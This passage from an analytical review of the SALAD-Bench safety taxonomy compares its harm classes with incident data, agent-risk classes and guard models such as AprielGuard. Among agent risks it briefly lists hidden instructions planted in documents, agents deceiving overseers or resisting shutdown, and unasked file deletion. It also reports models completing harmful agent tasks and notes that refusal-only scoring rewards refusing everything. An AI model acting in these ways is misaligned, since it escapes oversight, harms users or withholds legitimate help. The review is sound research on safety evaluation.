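| Financial or earnings loss | 52 | Scams; Financial fraud | 716 |
| Toxic content | 48 | The whole task Toxic content | More than 2,000 |
| Sexualization | 46 | Pornography, in part | 336 |
| Overburdening of ecosystems | 26 | Spam, in part | 230 |
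| Breach of ethics, values or norms | 25 | None | None |

Most of the frequent harms have at least a rough match in the taxonomy, which suggests that it is broad, but the proportions are very different. Impersonation occurred in 22% of the incidents, while Forge identity has 1.5% of the questions, a third as many as Theft.

Some matches are also weaker than they look. Many of the recorded copyright disputes concern how developers gathered their training data, while SALAD-Bench tests whether a model will copy something for a user. The incidents of sexualization mostly involved fake pornographic images of real people, made without their knowledge. SALAD-Bench's three adult content categories don't separate such material from erotic writing about invented adults, but OpenAI's current policy does.

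Most of the harms with no category don't begin with a harmful request. "Overburdening of ecosystems" refers to cases such as magazines that closed their submission pages because too many people sent in AI-written stories. Nobody would want a chatbot to refuse to write a short story, and the damage comes from the number of stories submitted. Another 13 incidents involved the erosion of due process. In the typical court case, someone asked a chatbot for help with a filing and didn't check the result, which cited cases that don't exist. A test made up of harmful questions can't detect this kind of failure, because the failure is a wrong answer to a harmless question.

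There are good reasons not to redesign a benchmark around these counts. The databases may contain too many deepfakes, because deepfakes make news, and too few cases of students and employees using AI against the rules, because they tend to hide it. Harm that builds up slowly rarely appears as a single incident. SALAD-Bench tests only systems that produce text, and only 219 of the 499 incidents involved such systems. The counts also don't measure severity. A benchmark should include questions about biological weapons even if no database has an incident of that kind.

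### Models that act

SALAD-Bench also has no class for harm that comes from a model's own conduct. Each question comes from a user who wants something harmful, and the model can only write a reply. An agent, which is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, can do harm in many other ways. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and sorted the risks into ten classes. One of them, direct misuse by a user, matches SALAD-Bench closely, and another, privacy, overlaps with it in part. The other eight have no real counterpart:

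- hidden instructions in web pages, emails or documents that the agent reads
- mistakes in the use of tools, such as a payment to the wrong account
- pursuit of a goal in ways that break unstated rules
- collusion or chains of errors among several agents
- corrupted or lost memory
- damage to the systems and physical surroundings in which the agent works
- loss of human control, as when an agent deceives its overseers or resists being shut down
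- unreliability, such as acting on invented information

An agent that has worked for a long time may run out of room for its history and replace it with a summary. If the summary leaves out the user's instruction to ask before deleting anything, the agent may delete files without asking. A chatbot test that categorizes harmful requests doesn't cover this failure, because nobody made a harmful request.

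Even for direct misuse, a good chatbot score may not carry over to agents. In AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the review, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about half of the harmful tasks it was given when it had tools, without any special rewording of the requests. In another, SafePro, most models behaved unsafely in about half of the cases or more, although they could recognize what was unsafe when asked. Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. If rankings differ this much between agent benchmarks, a ranking from a chatbot test is a poor guide to how models will rank on any of them.

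The omission was normal at the time. The review found only two agent safety benchmarks from 2023, the year before SALAD-Bench appeared. Even among the 40 that existed by March 2026, only six mainly test an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown.

### Is a long list of misuse requests worth having?

The incident study offers some support for one. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues recorded malicious use as the most common cause, behind 198 of the 499 incidents. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, so they could not have avoided the harm by using it more carefully. A refusal could have protected some of them. The predominance of malicious use may be particular to generative AI, because an earlier study of 639 incidents with AI of all kinds, which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues discuss, found that most harms were not malicious.

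SALAD-Bench's breadth also helps developers find problems that a narrower test would miss. Testing only for toxic language, for example, wouldn't show how a model handles requests for malware or scams. Many of the 66 categories could also be turned into tasks for agents. AgentHarm already includes fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, all of which SALAD-Bench covers.

The main argument against a long list is that some refusals matter more than others. Most people can write a fake restaurant review without help, so a chatbot's refusal prevents little, while refusing to help with a biological weapon could prevent far more harm. A list that gives each of these a category, but includes more questions about fake reviews, encourages developers to fix the failures that lower their score most, which may not be the most harmful ones.

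A long list also covers more ordinary subjects. SALAD-Bench's categories include law, medicine, labor and trade, which people have many legitimate questions about. Because a refusal always counts as safe, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Do-Not-Answer has the same weakness, and so do 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks, which measure only safety. A developer can detect the problem by adding harmless questions on the same subjects and checking whether the model still answers them.

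## Who has used the taxonomy, and for what?

A project uses the SALAD-Bench taxonomy only when it adopts the classes, for example to label new data or to define what a guard model should flag. Running the benchmark's questions to get an overall safety rate doesn't require the 66 categories, and neither does citing the benchmark or MD-Judge in a comparison of earlier work.

Much of the recent work with SALAD-Bench uses only its questions. Shaik and colleagues, for example, reported only overall scores, and the 2026 study of weak supervision ran SALAD-Bench as one test among several. ReasoningShield adopted the classes but regrouped them into its own scheme. The clearest example of adoption comes from the software company ServiceNow, whose researchers built a guard model around the 16 tasks.

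### AprielGuard

*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The model reads a single text, a conversation or a log of an agent's work, and judges both whether the content is unsafe and whether someone is trying to manipulate the AI system. If the content is unsafe, the model also lists the classes that the content violates.

The researchers wanted a broad, concise taxonomy that could cover harmful content and attacks together, and they also considered whether test data existed. They evaluated "various existing taxonomies" and chose the 16 tasks of SALAD-Bench as the most suitable, but they don't name the alternatives or show how they compared.

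Sixteen classes are a reasonable compromise between breadth and brevity, since their definitions fit easily into a prompt. The other criteria explain the choice less well. The SALAD-Bench tasks include no class for attacks, so the ServiceNow team added a separate taxonomy for them. The base set is already labeled with the chosen taxonomy, but the team didn't include it in the eleven datasets it used to test detection of unsafe content.

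The finer categories mattered most in the training data, all of which is synthetic. To improve coverage, Kasundra and colleagues generated unsafe examples for each of the 66 categories, using Mixtral-8x7B and in-house models without safety restrictions. The examples took eleven forms, including tweets, emails, forum posts and short stories, so the categories were applied to much more than questions. The team then removed near-duplicates and outputs in which a model had refused or written something safe.

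The finished set has about 328,000 examples, about 131,000 of them unsafe. An even spread would put roughly 2,000 unsafe examples in each category, but the researchers give no counts by category. They also had a language model write an explanation for each label. For unsafe examples, the prompt named the violated categories, so the taxonomy shaped both AprielGuard's verdicts and the reasons it learned to give.

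ServiceNow's copy of the taxonomy keeps all 66 category names, including "Paypal lending", an apparent copying error that may also have affected ServiceNow's synthetic examples. The definitions that AprielGuard receives with each text describe Risky financial practices as including "deceptive lending practices", which is closer to what OpenAI had prohibited.

These definitions take the same form as the rules for MD-Judge. Some clarify a category. For example, medical advice is a problem only if it is misleading, and Labor issues means unfair labor practices. Others are confusing. The tree places Terrorism under Toxic content, but the definitions mention it under Security threats and Illegal activities instead. Surveillance appears under both Privacy infringement and Influence operations.

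Overlaps between classes cause fewer problems in AprielGuard than in SALAD-Bench, because AprielGuard can assign several classes to one text. For example, it can label a fake review that accuses a restaurant of poisoning its guests as both fraud and defamation. AprielGuard's definitions also leave out SALAD-Bench's six domains, so the domains' misleading names cause no problems there.

### What AprielGuard's results show about the classes

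The table compares AprielGuard with four other guard models. The first two columns of scores come from eleven public datasets with 44,699 examples, and the third from ten datasets of attacks. The last column comes from ServiceNow's own test on agents' logs. The false alarm rate is the share of safe texts that a model flags as unsafe.

| Guard model | F1, unsafe content | False alarm rate | F1, attacks | F1, unsafe content in agents' logs |
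|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 0.88 | 11% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, lenient setting | 0.89 | 9% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.87 | 15% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.79 | 5% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, with reasoning | 0.85 | 14% | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Kasundra and colleagues write that AprielGuard outperforms existing guard models in every group of tests, but Qwen3Guard is slightly ahead on ordinary unsafe content. AprielGuard has a clear lead on attacks and agents' logs, though the result for logs depends on a benchmark that its own developers built. AprielGuard also recognized 96% of 4,991 questions from SALAD-Bench's attack-enhanced subset as attacks. This tests the added taxonomy of attacks, not the 16 classes of harm.

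None of these scores measures whether AprielGuard assigns the right class. The researchers reduced every comparison to a yes-or-no verdict because datasets and guard models use incompatible categories. They also didn't train a version on another taxonomy, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from SALAD-Bench's classes and how much from the large training set.

OpenAI supplies gpt-oss-safeguard without a default policy, so the ServiceNow team gave it AprielGuard's definitions. When both models wrote out their reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.85 on unsafe content and AprielGuard scored 0.87. This suggests that the 16 definitions are clear enough for a model with no special training on them to separate most safe texts from unsafe ones, though it might have done as well with a different list.

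To build the test on agents' logs, the team devised attacks on an agent's tools, memory and messages to other agents. The 16 tasks don't cover these attacks, so the team labeled them with another list of vulnerabilities.

### Two projects that chose AILuminate's hazards

Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) made a different choice in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, mainly for comparability with other systems. They wanted guard models small enough to run on an ordinary processor. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained small models to reproduce the labels.

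One team working on a guard model kept five benchmarks, including SALAD-Bench, out of training and used them for testing, but they started from AILuminate's 12 hazards when defining their classes. They argue that a public standard lets readers compare a guard model's verdicts with those of other systems and gives them something to cite, while a taxonomy invented for one project does neither.

They then merged the 12 hazards into seven classes, mostly because some had too few public examples or were hard for a classifier to tell apart. For instance, they combined violent crime with weapons, and hate speech with defamation. They also left out disinformation and elections because the relevant MLCommons hazard, which is not among the 12, was still changing. Many SALAD-Bench questions about fake news or historical revisionism therefore probably don't fit well in any of the seven classes.

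Even seven classes were hard to tell apart. Llama Guard 3, the best of the candidates for labeling the data, had an F1 of only 0.517 averaged over the classes. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues varied their training method, only correcting for the unequal class sizes made a decisive difference. A project that trained a small classifier on all 66 SALAD-Bench categories would face a more severe imbalance, unless it generated examples for the rare categories as ServiceNow did.

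The same project needed a separate test for false alarms, because SALAD-Bench and the other four test benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts. The researchers set aside 600 harmless prompts for this test. Their smallest text-generating model wrongly flagged 3.8% of them, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) also used the MLCommons hazards in *SalamahBench*, a benchmark of 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. They drew most of the prompts from nine existing datasets, which don't include SALAD-Bench, and converted those datasets' labels to the MLCommons hazards. They say they chose these hazards for compatibility with emerging practice. Two of the three guard models they used to score answers, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, already label content by these hazards.

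Ten of the 14 categories in one source, X-Safety, matched none of the hazards, so the researchers put their prompts in a class called Others. They also dropped specialized advice, which covers fields such as medicine and law. Under the MLCommons rules, such an answer may be safe if it tells the user to consult a professional, and the researchers judged that current guard models can't check this reliably. The same difficulty could affect SALAD-Bench's scores for Law advice and Medical advice.

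SalamahBench nevertheless supports Li and colleagues' case for reporting results by class. Averaged over the hazards, the Arabic model ALLaM 2 gave unsafe or controversial answers to 7.4% of prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and 8.3% in Moroccan Arabic, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But for prompts about intellectual property, the rate rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, an increase that barely shows in the average.

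Both projects value the MLCommons hazards because other people use the same list, and neither cites a flaw in SALAD-Bench as a reason for its choice. Each new guard model or benchmark based on the MLCommons list adds to that advantage. ServiceNow's choice gave AprielGuard a broader set of classes, but its developers couldn't compare it with other guard models class by class.

### How much use is normal?

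Developers make little use of most safety datasets when they release new models. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, and examined the publications that accompanied 29 leading models as of July 2024. Developers reported quantitative safety results for only 16 of the models, and for 11 of those, the results relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Across all 29 models, developers used just 14 open safety datasets, six of them only once.

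SALAD-Bench wasn't among the five most popular datasets in the review. The most popular was TruthfulQA, which eight releases used, followed by BBQ, AnthropicRedTeam, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. All five date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets reviewed appeared in 2023 or later. Developers seem to favor familiar tests, even when newer ones are better suited to chatbots. SALAD-Bench had also been public for only a few months by July 2024, and the count doesn't cover later use.

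Röttger and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine popular collections of benchmarks. These drew on 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one collection. Six appeared in more than two collections, including Do-Not-Answer but not SALAD-Bench. SALAD-Bench has over 20 times as many questions as Do-Not-Answer, so size and detail alone are evidently not enough to get a dataset included.

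The number of new datasets makes wide adoption harder. The review includes 59 from 2024, and 34 of those reused material from older datasets, as SALAD-Bench did. So researchers who want harmful questions can often find some of the same material elsewhere.

### Criticisms of safety benchmarks in general

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, and several of their general criticisms clearly apply to SALAD-Bench. They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only known risks that the builders defined in advance, as SALAD-Bench does by drawing its questions from a fixed list of harms. They also found that 68% rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer, which is how SALAD-Bench tests models too.

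In other respects SALAD-Bench does better than many other benchmarks. It draws on a published taxonomy and two usage policies, while only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues also object to combining very different harms into a single failure rate. Reporting SALAD-Bench's scores by class largely avoids that problem.

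A harder criticism concerns what the scores mean. Nearly four fifths of the benchmarks rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail, as SALAD-Bench does with its safety rate. This share depends on the test questions and is not the chance that a user will receive a harmful answer. To get closer to that chance, Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

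They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from a test based on AIR 2024's classes, and the shares of queries come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. The table uses the figures in their appendix because the main text has the refusal rates for violence and sexual content the wrong way round.

| Kind of content | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
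|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold. Someone could do the same calculation with SALAD-Bench's class scores if they estimated how often each kind of request occurs in practice. The result would be rough, because real requests differ from test questions in wording and difficulty.

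On these figures, a developer who looked only at frequency would work on sexual content and neglect self-harm, although one bad answer to a suicidal user could do far more harm than many erotic stories. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend multiplying frequency by severity. SALAD-Bench doesn't distinguish levels of severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks do, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

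Their doubts about fixed labels apply most directly to the taxonomy. They cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into groups with different functions, such as planning an attack and role-playing a story. SALAD-Bench sorts questions by subject and doesn't separate these functions. Because GPT-3.5 was told to write questions about methods and tools, its questions probably lean toward planning. A high safety rate for Violent crimes may therefore show that a model refuses to plan an assault, but show little about how it handles a violent story.
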